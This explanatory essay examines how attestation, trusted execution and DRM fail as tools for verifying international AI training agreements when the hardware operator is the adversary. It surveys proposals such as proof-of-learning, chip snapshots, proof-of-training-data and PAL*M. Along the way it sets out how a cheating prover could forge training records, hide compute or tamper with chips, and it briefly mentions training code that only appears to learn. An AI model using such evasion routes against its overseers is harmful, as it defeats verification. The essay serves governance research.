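# When the operator is the adversary: how attestation, trusted execution and DRM fail as tools of AI verification

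## Attestation, trusted execution and DRM, and whom each was built to stop

Attestation, trusted execution and digital rights management (DRM) are techniques for making a computer behave dependably when somebody else controls it. In attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, and a remote party checks the signature. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor with memory and code that the hardware shields from the machine's other software. DRM uses encryption and locked-down devices to let customers watch a film, play a game or use a function only on the seller's terms. All three have been sold for years, in laptops, rented servers and media players.

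Researchers who work on enforcing AI agreements want to use attestation, trusted execution and DRM. A company or a state might promise to keep its training runs below some size, and the other parties would want evidence from the chips that it had done so. But whoever makes the promise is usually also the operator, the party that possesses and runs the hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) contrasts the commercial adversary, a dishonest service provider who wants to cut corners, with the adversary under an international treaty, a nation-state that wants to train models covertly. The nation-state may also have early physical access to data centres and leverage over the chip makers.

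### What a threat model promises

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and which attacks a design is not meant to stop. Every security guarantee has a threat model, whether or not it is written down, and holds only under that model's assumptions.

In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe how developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, traditionally pictured attackers as ordinary programs on the machine, plus a few outsiders who could reach the kernel through a network or a port such as USB. Under those assumptions, developers had no reason to make a driver check the data it receives from hardware. But if the driver runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, on a server that the attacker runs, the attacker supplies the "hardware" and the same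 driver code is no longer protected.

For rented servers, ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four attackers:

- another tenant on the same machine;
- a malicious administrator, who can start, alter and inspect workloads;
- a physical attacker, who can reach the memory and the wiring;
- the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, who can copy the secret keys inside the chip or coerce a supplier into doing so.

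Ordinary virtual machines should already stop a malicious tenant. Confidential computing, the commercial name for running work inside attested TEEs, is designed to stop a malicious administrator. According to ANSSI, vendors exclude physical and supply-chain attackers from their security targets.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include hardware vendors and cloud providers, states its goal in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as reducing the access of a machine's owner or operator until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". It concedes that this phrase assumes a certain kind of attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. The goal also excludes attacks on availability, because an operator can always switch the machine off.

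### A chip that records how the computer started

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip, usually on a computer's motherboard, that stores keys and a record, made up of hashes, of how the machine started up. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string, so the hash of a program identifies it. A measurement is a hash of the code and settings that a machine loads.

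At power-on, a small fixed program measures the firmware before starting it. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Each stage hands its measurement to the TPM, which folds it into a register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, v)$$

Here $v$ is the new measurement, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot write to it directly. A malicious program that loads third can therefore add a fourth entry but cannot remove its own, because it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen value.

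The program at the bottom of that chain has nothing beneath it to measure it. A root of trust is a component or organisation whose honesty every later check depends on. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' reference document on attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues apply the term to components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. The TPM also depends on the stages above it, because it never inspects software and records whatever they send it.

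The TPM was built to stop malicious software. It stores a record of a laptop's startup where a rootkit (malware that hides beneath the operating system) cannot change it, so the owner can check whether a rootkit has altered the startup. Early TPM specifications assumed that an attacker could carry out a simple hardware attack at most. That assumption is reasonable when the person with physical access to the chip is also the person it protects.

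### One attestation from start to finish

Confidential computing applies the same idea to machines that the user does not own. Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a cloud company's server. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines on that server and can ordinarily read everything inside them. So the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a TEE. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens on Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

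First, the hypervisor, which the hospital distrusts, loads the code into memory. This is safe because the TDX module, a component signed by Intel, hashes each page's address and contents in 256-byte blocks as the page arrives, and combines the results into a register using the formula above. If the hypervisor loads the wrong code, the register will hold the wrong value. A final call permanently closes that register to changes. Four other registers stay open to record software that starts later, such as the operating system.

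The hospital, now the verifier, sends a nonce, which is a random number it has never used before. An agent program inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the TDX module and gets back a report containing the nonce, the register values and the version numbers of the processor's firmware. The processor seals this report with a key that never leaves the chip, so only that processor can check it. A small Intel program on the server, the Quoting Enclave, therefore confirms the seal and replaces it with a digital signature that anyone can check. It makes the signature with a secret key called the attestation key.

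A signature proves little until the verifier knows whose key made it, so Intel provides a chain of certificates. The server's own key certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the server's key after confirming, at registration, that the request came from genuine processors in good standing. The hospital follows the chain up to Intel and checks whether Intel has revoked any key in it, that is, declared it no longer trusted.

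Three comparisons remain. The firmware versions must be current, because even a genuine chip can have known vulnerabilities. The nonce must be the one the hospital sent, or somebody may be replaying an old report. And the measurements must equal the reference values, which are hashes of the software the hospital meant to run. A match shows which code started, but someone has to read that code to judge whether it does the right thing.

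Attestation is most useful when something depends on the result. In a setup Cheng and colleagues describe, the virtual machine's disk arrives encrypted, and the customer's server releases the key only after all the checks have passed. The wrong software can still run, but without the key it can't decrypt any patient records on the disk.

### Encrypted memory, for one program or a whole machine

After the attestation report, privacy depends on memory encryption. Data are in clear text inside the processor package because the processor has to read them to compute on them. The processor encrypts data before sending them to the separate memory chips, using a key that it generates for each virtual machine and does not expose to any software. The hypervisor still decides which memory each virtual machine gets, but it can read only ciphertext there.

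Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from overwriting memory he cannot read. TDX offers two defences against this. The lighter one attaches an ownership bit to each small block of memory. A write by outside software clears the bit. When the virtual machine next reads the block, the hardware flags it, and the TDX module can shut the virtual machine down. The heavier defence adds a 28-bit cryptographic checksum, which also catches changes made directly in the memory chips. A blind forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts.

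The original version of AMD's counterpart, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypted only memory. A successor, SEV-ES, also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers. The current form, SEV-SNP, adds a table that the hardware uses to track the owner of each page of memory, so that the hypervisor cannot corrupt or swap pages undetected.

Both TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are designed to protect only the sensitive part of a program, which the developer must separate from the rest. This allows a smaller trusted computing base (everything that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold), which is easier to review. But ANSSI recounts that splitting applications proved so awkward that developers turned to frameworks that run entire programs inside the enclave, which removed that advantage. SGX also handled memory-intensive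 work poorly and did not support graphics processors. A confidential virtual machine runs existing software unmodified, but its trusted computing base includes the whole operating system inside it.

TDX still depends on SGX, because the Quoting Enclave that signs TDX reports is an SGX enclave. Anyone who extracts an attestation key from SGX can therefore also forge reports about TDX machines.

### Nvidia's GPU mode

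Large AI models are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), whose processors and memory are outside the reach of the protections just described. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its H100 generation. Because Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the mode works, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. The mode "cannot operate independently" and needs a confidential virtual machine on the host's ordinary processor, under TDX or AMD's SEV. That virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it has in effect broken the GPU's protection too.

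The GPU's attestation resembles Intel's. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurement records. The verifier checks five certificates leading up to Nvidia's own, uses an Nvidia service to check whether any of them has been revoked, and fetches the expected measurements from another Nvidia service. In the setup Gu and colleagues examined, this verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine. A remote party therefore learns about the GPU through software on the host, and has reason to trust that software only if the host processor's attestation is sound.

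The design treats the connection between host and GPU as hostile. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys. The virtual machine then encrypts the data and places them in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its memory, where they must be in plaintext for the GPU to process them. A firewall blocks the host's access to that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's register space from the host, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values in ordinary mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. That still leaves 1,042 readable fields, and Nvidia has not documented what most of them do.

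Confidential computing causes a modest loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips under TDX. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% when running finished models on a well-configured system, and by 10–13% when training across all eight GPUs. The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and measured a single server, so the figures do not cover traffic between the many servers of a large training run.

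The vendors of these products describe much the same enemy. Intel offers customers a way to stop trusting the cloud platform's firmware, software, devices and operators, and promises protection from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks". Kodalapura, writing for Intel's security research team, lists adversaries ranging from malicious insiders to compromised hypervisors. Google stresses insider risk in a review of TDX. These are threats inside a cloud company that itself wants to keep its customers and has chosen to buy hardware that restricts its own administrators. ANSSI advises customers who think the company itself may be hostile not to rely on confidential computing, but to change provider or use dedicated hardware on premises they control.

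### DRM and the quarrel over the owner

DRM is in a more awkward position because it has to stop the device's owner. A publisher encrypts a film and sells it to people whose players contain the key. The player decrypts the film to show it, but its maker has designed it not to reveal the key or the decrypted file. Manufacturers restrict device functions in a similar way. A games console won't run programs that lack the manufacturer's signature, and some devices ship with a feature switched off until the seller issues a licence. Ordinary encryption protects the sender and receiver from an eavesdropper, but DRM has to protect the film from the receiver, who has the ciphertext, the key and the device at home with unlimited time. Owners have repeatedly extracted the keys.

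Such a scheme can use attestation to control access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sells devices containing an encrypted machine-learning model. The device attests to the manufacturer's server, which then releases the decryption key. The manufacturer wants to hide the model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

Soon after the industry announced the TPM, people argued publicly over whether it was DRM in disguise. In 2002 the security researcher Ross Anderson and other critics attacked the chip's forerunner, known as TCPA, as a tool for enforcing DRM against consumers. Safford (2002) of IBM replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* that the critics had conflated separate technologies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still warned that the TPM's features would shift power away from PC owners (EFF 2004). In separate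 comments, EFF compared a computer that cannot prove what it runs to the secret ballot. Nobody can punish or reward voters for a choice they cannot prove, or computer owners for software they cannot prove they run.

Linux Journal's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed a compromise that would let a physically present owner make the TPM attest to any values the owner chose. The override would not weaken an owner's protection against malware, since malware cannot be physically present and the owner knows when the override is on. It would make attestation useless to a film studio or an inspector checking a training run, because the owner is the party they distrust. The same chip can serve the owner or the studio, and *Yes, Trusted Computing Is Used For DRM* (Dornan, 2006) reported that in February 2006 Lenovo demonstrated a system that used TPMs for DRM.

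| Mechanism | Whom it protects | Intended adversary | Position of the hardware's owner or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | The computer's owner | Malicious software | Trusted |
| Confidential computing (SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Nvidia's GPU mode) | The customer who rents the machine | The cloud's software and administrators | Distrusted as a controller of software, largely trusted not to attack the chips |
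| DRM | The publisher or manufacturer | The device's owner | The attacker |

A threat model is inverted when a mechanism is used against a party its designers trusted. Using a TPM's report as evidence against the machine's owner is an inversion. So is relying on confidential computing when the cloud operator may be willing to take the server apart. DRM's designers treated the owner as the attacker from the start, so it involves no inversion. It is a precedent for AI verification, with a long public record of what happens when hardware has to keep secrets from the person who holds it.

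## What training-run verification asks the hardware to prove

A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company only wants to know that one server is running the hospital's own software. An inspector checking an AI agreement also cares what the company does with the rest of the data center, and did not write the software running on any of the servers.

### Three claims

Suppose a company has promised not to train models on certain biological data, and gives an inspector a declaration of everything its chips have done. The company is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides what the verifier must check into separate claims. The declaration must be accurate, meaning that the company trained the model it describes on the data it lists. The declared work must obey the rule. The declaration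 must also be complete, meaning that the company ran nothing else on a large scale.

A dishonest company can attack any of these. It can lie about the training data, or list the forbidden data openly and hope nobody notices. It can also truthfully declare a legal run and train something else, either on the same chips a month later or in a data centre the inspector doesn't know about.

If all three claims hold, there was no large violation. Baker and colleagues caution that a prover could misdescribe half of a forbidden run and leave the other half undeclared, so that neither half counts as large. They therefore suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the real limit. They also point out that a rational cheat will target whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so the regime is only about as good as its weakest check.

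Attestation helps much more with accuracy than with completeness. A signed report is evidence that certain code ran on a certain chip, but no number of these reports can show that nothing else ran. That could be enough for an agreement that only requires each party to run a safety test on a named model, because the verifier can ignore everything else in the building. A cap on training also requires completeness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers an agreement with a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, and concludes that inspectors must verify all the compute above it.

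### Repeating part of the run

The verifier could retrain the model and compare the results instead of trusting the prover's hardware. But a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. Proof-of-learning is a version of this check that takes less computing power.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps, each using a small batch of data, and developers save copies called checkpoints along the way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the developer keep these checkpoints together with a record of which batches it used in which order. The verifier picks some pairs of checkpoints $k$ steps apart, starts from the earlier one, reruns the $k$ steps and checks that

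$$\|W'_{i+k} - W_{i+k}\| < \varepsilon$$

where $W_{i+k}$ is the checkpoint the developer saved and $W'_{i+k}$ is the one the verifier obtained. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because two identical runs on real hardware drift slightly apart.

Jia and colleagues wanted a way to settle who owns a stolen model and to check work that a developer has outsourced to untrusted computers. In the ownership dispute, the party that trained the model is honest and the thief is the one cheating. The thief may have the finished weights and even the training data, but not the random choices made during training, and succeeds only by faking a training record with less computation than the training itself took. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as training did.

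An AI agreement also inverts the threat model of proof-of-learning, even though proof-of-learning involves no trusted chip. The suspect is the party that trained the model, which knows every random choice made in training and might be willing to spend twice the cost of a run to hide what the run was.

Proof-of-learning also turned out to be weak against the adversary it was designed for. Later researchers forged records that passed the checks, in some cases by exploiting the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites work by Fang and colleagues that found "systemic vulnerabilities", which researchers cannot fully fix without a better understanding of optimisation, the mathematics of how training adjusts weights.

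Even perfect training-run verification would support only the claim that the developer's account of how a particular model was trained is accurate. The developer still decides which models to submit.

### Snapshots that tie the record to a chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep their own evidence of the training they run. A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the weights. Occasionally, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the slice and computes its hash. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. The operator stores the copy. The firmware either stores the hash in on-chip memory that only it can write to, or has the chip sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts.

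Inspectors later examine a random sample of the operator's chips, large enough that any big training run has probably left a snapshot on at least one of them. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the operator has to produce a training transcript that leads to it, consisting of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.

Shavit hopes that one slice of the weights is enough to identify a training run. Even after rounding every weight to a single bit, a slice has far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, and the dataset and settings almost completely determine which one ends up on the chip. It is plausible, though unproven, that nobody could find a second legitimate training history that ends in the same slice.

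Developers will not want to hand over their data and weights, so the prover first gives the verifier only hashes of the training transcript. The prover then reveals the transcript itself inside a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. There the verifier reruns segments of the training, as in proof-of-learning, and checks whether the run obeyed the rule.

The scheme is meant to establish all three claims. The match between snapshot and transcript supports accuracy, the tests inside the trusted cluster support compliance, and the random sampling supports completeness. The sampling works only if the verifier knows which chips exist, so Shavit adds a register that records each chip's owners from the factory onward.

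Shavit borrows signed firmware and attestation from trusted computing. The chip must refuse any firmware its maker has not signed, and the maker must sign only firmware that takes snapshots. Nvidia has already used firmware in a comparable way to limit cryptocurrency mining on GPUs its customers had bought.

Shavit assumes that the operator is a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. This assumption matters because Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and its firmware checks. The scheme therefore relies on detecting the tampering afterward, since most hardware attacks damage the chip and an inspector who later examines it should see the damage. Against a determined state, then, the scheme depends mainly on inspection, and attestation mainly reduces how often anyone has to inspect.

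Another problem, which may be just as serious, is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from neural networks. Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt until someone finds a way to do this. The guarantee is then far from complete, because it covers only the chips "that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor".

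### Making the transcript harder to fake

Shavit left open how to tell a real transcript from a forged one when the forger did the original training and has money to spend. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered a partial answer called proof-of-training-data, in which a verifier tries to establish which data produced a given set of weights.

The first part of the answer takes away the prover's freedom to choose a convenient starting point. The prover must derive the run's random seed from the dataset itself:

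$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items of data, $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number that lets the prover run several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of one document scrambles both. A prover who wants to invent a second dataset for an existing model therefore cannot tune the data to steer the weights towards that model's.

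The second part is a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues noticed that language models briefly memorise whatever they have just seen. They measure this as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error, $d$ is an item from the training data and $d'$ ranges over items held back from training. The score is high when the model predicts $d$ unusually well. In an honest transcript it peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on $d$, then fades. A made-up checkpoint lacks the pattern. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data, and with a 1% sample the new tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. Retraining suspicious segments costs extra.

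Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. The tests detected transcripts stitched together from two different runs, and checkpoints made by averaging others. Undeclared data was harder to detect. When the experimenters secretly added 50% more text to one segment, or 5% more data as computer code, the memorisation test missed it, because a verifier cannot test for documents it doesn't know about. However, the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy. A prover who added a modest amount of data to only a few segments would escape detection.

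Proof-of-training-data assumes a much stronger adversary than proof-of-learning does, one that knows everything about the run and can spend more than the run cost. It needs nothing from the prover's chips, but the prover must disclose the data and weights, and the verifier must own hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can tell from it whether the data broke a rule, so the method supports accuracy directly and compliance indirectly.

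Verification that requires the prover to commit to its training data in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training. This is a major limitation, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. Baker and colleagues think verifiers might address it by checking how the developer generated the data, but this is still only a suggestion. They also raise the possibility that dishonest training code could load a precomputed answer and only appear to learn it. Existing defences might catch this, but nobody has tested them much.

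The three claims are logically separate, but evidence for one can support another. If the verifier could establish completeness by accounting for every hour of the prover's computing time, the prover would have little left for forgery, and the weaker assumptions behind proof-of-learning would become reasonable again.

### Certificates signed by the chips

Recomputation happens after the work is done, on someone else's machine. Baker and colleagues also describe a design in which the prover's own chips certify their work as they do it. The certificates depend on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting any system software that lacks an approved signature. If the approved software stays in control, it can monitor everything that runs on top of it.

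When the prover loads a job, it labels the job as training or inference (running a finished model) and states where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares these labels with what the job does. For example, chips training a model together repeatedly pool their updates, so the memory labeled as holding weights should be involved in that exchange. A prover could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary output, so checking only what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough. If the job matches its labels, the chip signs a certificate stating that this code and this data produced this model.

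To check compliance, the system software can run the agreed tests itself. Alternatively, the verifier's test can run on the prover's model inside a TEE, where the prover cannot see the questions and the verifier learns only the result, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the confidential part of this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

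Certificates cannot prove completeness if the prover can discard some of them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that each chip count its certificates in storage that the prover cannot edit, or record the computing time behind each one so that the verifier can check whether the total adds up. With these additions, the certificates could support all three claims inside known data centres, but they would not reveal a hidden data centre.

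The design assumes that the operator cannot switch off secure boot, extract the signing key or slip doctored chips into the cluster without leaving a trace. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips, or the next generation, are robust enough for this. By their figures, a mistake would cost $120 billion, the price of replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each. Nobody has yet solved the software problem of finding the weights in memory when the prover is trying to hide them. An open-source version of the certificates exists, but it is limited and does not stop a prover from leaving jobs out.

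Some researchers doubt on-chip security and have turned to monitoring the chip from outside. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps that record a cluster's network traffic as evidence for accuracy and completeness.

### Attesting facts about a model

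*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is less ambitious than the certificates and much closer to working. It runs on commercially available hardware, an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. Ordinary attestation shows a remote party which software a machine loaded. PAL\*M also reports what the software did, for instance that a particular dataset and settings produced a particular model, or that a model got a certain score on a test.

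PAL\*M runs the work inside a confidential virtual machine, which hashes the inputs as it reads them, trains or tests the model on the GPU, and hashes the result. The virtual machine passes these hashes to the TDX module with the name of the operation and a challenge from the requester. The module includes them in its report, which Intel's Quoting Enclave signs. The evidence also includes the GPU's own attestation. A regulator can check all this without seeing the data or the model, but needs reference values to identify what each hash represents. PAL\*M relies on a trusted authority to supply those values.

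Large datasets caused the main technical difficulty. They usually stay on disk, outside the protected memory, and training software reads the records in random order. An operator could swap a record after the software had checked it. So PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment of use and multiplies the hashes together:

$$\text{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

Here $d_i$ is a record, $i$ is its position in the dataset, and the multiplication uses a finite number system so that the result stays a fixed size. The product doesn't depend on the order in which the software reads the records, so a verifier can compare it with a known value. Including the position lets the verifier detect an operator who supplies a different record from the one requested.

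Training GPT-2 on a collection of books in the confidential virtual machine took 401 minutes without these measurements and 425 minutes with them, about 6% longer. The difference was negligible when the dataset fitted into protected memory. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) took at most 2.3% longer on three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip, but they are far slower. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an older image-recognition network.

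PAL\*M helps verify accuracy, and it helps verify compliance when the rule concerns something PAL\*M can measure. It does not help verify completeness, because it produces a report only when someone requests one.

The protocol assumes, as a cloud customer would, that the adversary controls the host's software, disk and network but that the processor and GPU are trustworthy. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to confirm that the protocol is secure under those assumptions, which exclude physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus or swapping GPUs. Excluding them may be reasonable if a regulator is checking a company that rents its machines from an independent cloud provider. But if the company owns the data centre, the proof doesn't cover the attacks that ownership makes easiest.

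### What works in 2026

| Proposal | Mechanism it borrows | Claims it could support | What it assumes about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Recomputation | Accuracy | Cannot fake a record for less than the cost of training |
| Shavit's snapshots | Signed firmware, attestation, inspection | All three, for monitored chips | Fears detection and cannot tamper invisibly |
| Proof-of-training-data | Recomputation and hashing | Accuracy, and compliance with rules on data | Discloses the transcript and cannot break the hash function |
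| Workload certificates | Secure boot, confidential computing | All three, in known data centres | Cannot defeat secure boot without leaving a trace |
| PAL\*M | Processor and GPU attestation | Accuracy, and compliance for measurable properties | Attacks software but not hardware |

Nobody has shown any of these working on a training run of the size an agreement would cover. PAL\*M is a complete prototype, but it runs on one GPU and assumes the model fits in that GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a larger system could attest to its own share of the data. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work, partly because some machines might be corrupt.

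The hardware has advanced faster than the verification research. Asad and Grunseid ran training tests on eight GPUs with models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters, though they did not measure the overhead of attestation. Any survey that describes confidential computing as a single-GPU technology is therefore out of date.

Confidential mode is awkward to use across multiple servers. In large clusters, network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel through the main processors of both servers. A newer standard for attaching devices securely should eventually remove this detour, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. A verifier checking thousands of chips would also need evidence that covers the whole cluster, which faster connections would not provide.

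Commercial TEE services are incomplete even for the easier job of running finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon both rent out TEEs, but that their main services for using AI models, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, do not offer TEE-protected inference.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, no working prototype exists of a chip that securely counts its own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

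## What changes when the operator is the adversary

Purpose-built verification chips may be most of a decade away, so an agreement signed sooner would have to rely on processors already on sale. Those processors were designed to guard against a different adversary from the one such an agreement would face. Explaining the difference requires distinguishing four roles: the chipmaker, the operator, the verifier and the workload owner, who supplies the code and data.

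When a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine, the cloud company is the operator. The hospital owns the workload, acts as the verifier, and is buying protection against the operator. Under an AI agreement, the developer under inspection usually both owns the workload and operates the machine, and the verifier is an outsider. Even if a separate company runs the data centre, it may collude with the developer, which Gloria Z considers more likely under a treaty than in commerce.

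### Protections that came from the customer

The hospital protects its patient records partly by withholding the key to them until the attestation report passes. An inspector usually has no such key to withhold, because the weights and training data already belong to the developer. After a bad report, the inspector can only refuse to certify the run or ask for a visit.

The hospital also decides what code runs. A TEE prevents the host from reading a virtual machine's memory, but it does not prevent the code inside from sending the contents to another server. Gloria Z points out that such code would expose all the data without breaking the encryption. The hospital has no reason to run it, but a developer under inspection might if the virtual machine held something that belonged to the verifier, such as secret test questions.

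Side channels raise a similar problem. A side channel is a signal, such as timing or power use, that leaks information about a computation. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of an encryption method that multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, one binary digit at a time. The processor does a doubling for each 0, and a doubling and an addition for each 1, so anyone who can measure its power use can read off the digits. A programmer can prevent this by making the processor do a useless addition at every 0. The Consortium holds chipmakers, other vendors and application developers jointly responsible for such defences, but in AI verification the application developer may work for the adversary.

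The four roles also allow a more exact definition of inversion. Every guarantee depends on certain parties behaving in certain ways, such as the operator leaving the server's case shut. The threat model is inverted if the verifier has to assume that one of those parties might deliberately violate that requirement. For example, using confidential computing against an operator who might solder something to the memory inverts its threat model. Using it against one who might install a malicious hypervisor does not, because confidential computing already distrusts the operator's software.

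### Schoen, Anderson and the owner as enemy

Critics of the TPM noticed this change of roles more than twenty years ago and wanted to prevent it. In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Seth Schoen (2003) complained that the designers were deliberately supporting threat models that count a computer's owner as a threat, without publicly giving this as a reason. Schoen argued that attestation benefits the owner only when the recipient of the report shares the owner's interests. Some online banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by having another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank would receive either a true report or none, and a missing report would look suspicious. In EFF's announcement of the analysis, Schoen denied that "treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys"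 was progress.

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Ross Anderson (2003) responded to the claim that trusted computing would improve security with the question "security for whom?" His answer was the PC vendor, the software supplier and the content industry. He also reported a milder view from Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham thought that some applications have to constrain the user, as when a car's odometer has to resist a seller who wants to wind it back, and that DRM on a PC likewise has to treat the user as the enemy. The odometer resembles AI verification more closely than DRM on a film does, because it protects outsiders from a false statement by the owner.

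Some of the developers replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to give a report. Schoen thought this unrealistic, because services could turn away anyone who declined. An anonymous blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), countered that many of those services might not exist without attestation, so owners would lose nothing they already had.

The sharpest disagreement was over the owner override, Schoen's proposal to let owners falsify their own chips' reports. The blog post compared it to improving certificates by letting anyone forge them. Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, objected that it would disable not only DRM but every service whose threat model includes malicious users. Schoen had largely conceded this. With the override, nobody could prevent cheating in online games or distributed computing projects, or control what happened to data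 sent to an adversary's computer. Schoen thought the override was worth these losses. Bechtold suggested keeping the reports truthful and regulating their use instead, so that a company could reject insecure software but not a competitor's. According to Schoen's article in Linux Journal, the chip companies resisted the override.

A verifier of AI training wants what Schoen objected to, a report that the owner cannot falsify. But the chip's defenders never claimed that it could withstand a determined owner. Replying to Anderson, Safford wrote that its designers meant it to protect the user's data from outside attack, and that defending against the owner is "a much harder problem". They had not built it to resist someone measuring its power use, radio emissions or timing, and the target for its official security evaluation left out hardware tamper resistance. Safford offered this as evidence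 that the chip was not meant for DRM, but it is equally good evidence that an inspector should not rely on that chip alone.

### The argument in four steps

The same reasoning applies to confidential computing:

1. A security guarantee holds only under its assumptions.
2. Confidential computing assumes that the operator guards the machine physically, installs security patches and gains nothing from a false report.
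3. A prover that intends to cheat and runs its own hardware satisfies none of these assumptions.
4. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to AI verification without new support.

SGX has already illustrated the first premise. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, enclaves like SGX were a DRM technology for single-tenant desktops before cloud providers considered them for servers shared by many customers. Researchers published the first side-channel attacks on SGX in 2017, and a year later the Foreshadow attack could read arbitrary SGX memory.

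Even if the premise is right, a guarantee may lose an assumption and keep some of its value. A verifier could aim only to make attacks uneconomic, as the Confidential Computing Consortium does. But the verifier would have to work out what an attack would cost the particular prover, and could not simply rely on the vendor's assurance to cloud customers.

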